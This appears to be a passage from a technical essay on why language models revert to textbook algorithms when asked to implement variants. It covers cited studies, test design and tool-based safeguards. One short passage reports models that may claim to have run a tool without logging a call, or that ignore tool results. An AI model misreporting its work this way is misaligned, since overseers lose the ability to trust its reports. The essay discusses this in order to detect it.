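Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, tested later open models, mainly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families. They had GPT-5 change one piece of logic in each of 1,518 programming tasks and adjust the description to match. The models lost an average of 12% of their original accuracy on the simpler of two benchmarks and 46% on the harder one. Rewording the descriptions without changing the tasks reduced accuracy by only 0% and 5%, respectively, so the new wording can't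 explain most of the loss.

These losses are not reversion rates. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the new programs resembled the original solutions in text and structure, but a correct solution with one changed element also resembles the original. Running the programs on inputs for which the original and the variant give different outputs would show how many behaved like the original.

A program that runs without errors can still be unfaithful to its instructions. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5*, Kozyreva and Hoque (2026) altered the formal description of a digital signature format in 1,500 ways. One kind of change turned "at least 8 bytes of padding" into "fewer than 8". GPT-5-nano then wrote a script to generate data for each altered format, with instructions not to modify the description. Although 99.8% of the scripts ran,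 only 17.5% implemented the description faithfully. The closest result to a reversion came from changes to constraints, such as the padding rule, where the model ignored the change completely in 8.1% of cases.

GPT-5-nano is a small model, and some of the altered descriptions contradicted themselves, so a larger model with a consistent procedure should do better. *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 strayed from an assigned idea less often than smaller open models did, but gives no rates. The paper's system still has a model read each finished program and judge whether it follows the idea fully, partly or not at all.

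Models reliably write a standard algorithm when the prompt names it. In *The Invisible Lottery* (2026), they wrote the requested algorithm in 118 of 120 runs, counting close equivalents. A variant usually has no established name for the prompt to use.

The pseudocode can also cause the change. In *Can Emulating Semantic Translation Help LLMs with Code Translation?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) had models summarise programs as pseudocode and then write them in another programming language. Short summaries sometimes left out a custom step, and the new program became a general version of the algorithm. Ambiguous wording caused other errors. "For i from 0 to length of nums" leaves unclear whether the loop includes the last value, and one model included it when the original program didn't. Another program computed a + (k − 1) / a − 1, which gives 4 for a = 3 and k = 9 when the division rounds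 down. The summary described dividing "by a − 1", and the resulting program would give 7.

### Supplying fixed code

To prevent the model from restoring the textbook version, the designer can write the code once, test it, and give the model a tool that runs it. The model then supplies the list but never rewrites the procedure. The code should come with tests on distinguishing inputs, with expected results that someone has worked out by hand:

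```
assert two_passes([5, 4, 3, 2, 1]) == [3, 2, 1, 4, 5]
assert two_passes([2, 3, 4, 5, 1]) == [2, 3, 1, 4, 5]
```

If a programmer or a coding agent later "corrects" the function to a full sort, both lines produce an error. A test on 5, 1, 4, 2, 3 would still pass.

Tests that a model derives from its own code are less useful. *Pseudo2CodeQA* (Rahman, Koana and Danish, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes pseudocode, then code, then tests based on both. If the code contained the textbook version, the tests might also check for the textbook result. The paper's benchmark scores how closely code follows pseudocode, but it uses ordinary tasks rather than variants, so a model could score well by writing the usual solution.

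A model may not use a tool even when one is available. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 called the interpreter on 99.8% of mathematics problems chosen to encourage the use of code, and GPT-5 on 73.7%. The software's log should therefore contain an interpreter call for every run, since a sentence in the reply such as "I ran the procedure" isn't enough to establish that the model made one.

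A model may also call the tool and then ignore its output, which *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) names "Tool Ignored". In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025), models often distrusted correct results and recalculated them by hand. Variants could make this worse, because a correct result such as 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 looks like the output of a broken sort. The simplest protection is for the software to send the tool's result straight to the user or the next program. If the list is already in a file, the software can also read it from there, so the model can't miscopy the input.

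### Procedures that also need judgement

When a procedure includes judgements, such as which of two customer complaints is more serious, code can run the loops while a model makes the judgements, as in Chain of Code. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar division for images in ViperGPT, where a model writes Python code that calls separate vision models.

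Handing the run to an interpreter can be cheaper than using a reasoning model for everything. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) reports that ordinary models with an interpreter and a few examples matched or beat expensively trained reasoning models on a range of tasks. The ordinary models handled planning and context in language and used code for exact calculation and control flow.

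The cost also depends on how the procedure uses the judgements. Suppose a company wants to run the two-pass sort on 40 complaints:

| Arrangement | Model calls | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One prompt for everything | 1, with long working | Judgements, skipped steps, extra passes |
| Code runs the passes and asks about each pair | 78 | Judgements |
| A model rates each complaint once, then code runs the passes | 40 | Judgements, ratings that are too coarse |

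With a separate call for each pair, the model reads each complaint about four times on average. With ratings, it reads each one once, and a person can check the 40 ratings before the code uses them. If each judgement has a 99% chance of being right, all 40 ratings are right in about 67% of runs, and all 78 comparisons are right in about 46%. But models may be better at comparing two complaints than at giving one an absolute score, so the company would have to measure both error rates on its own data.

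A model can still revert when it makes a judgement. Suppose the company defines a serious complaint as one that has gone unanswered for more than 30 days. Code can apply this rule by checking the dates, without a model. But if the rule is that any complaint hinting at a safety risk outranks any complaint about money, a model has to read the text, and it may use the ordinary meaning of "serious" instead. It could then rank a large billing error above a passing remark about a warm plug.

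Pairs like this are distinguishing inputs for the judgement, because the company's rule and the ordinary meaning give different answers. No interpreter can supply the correct answers, so people at the company have to label the pairs. The same sampling arithmetic then applies, but as with yes-or-no outputs, an ordinary misjudgement looks the same as a reversion. Adding pairs on which the rule and the ordinary meaning agree provides a rough control. If the model does well on those and badly on the distinguishing pairs, it is probably using the ordinary meaning.
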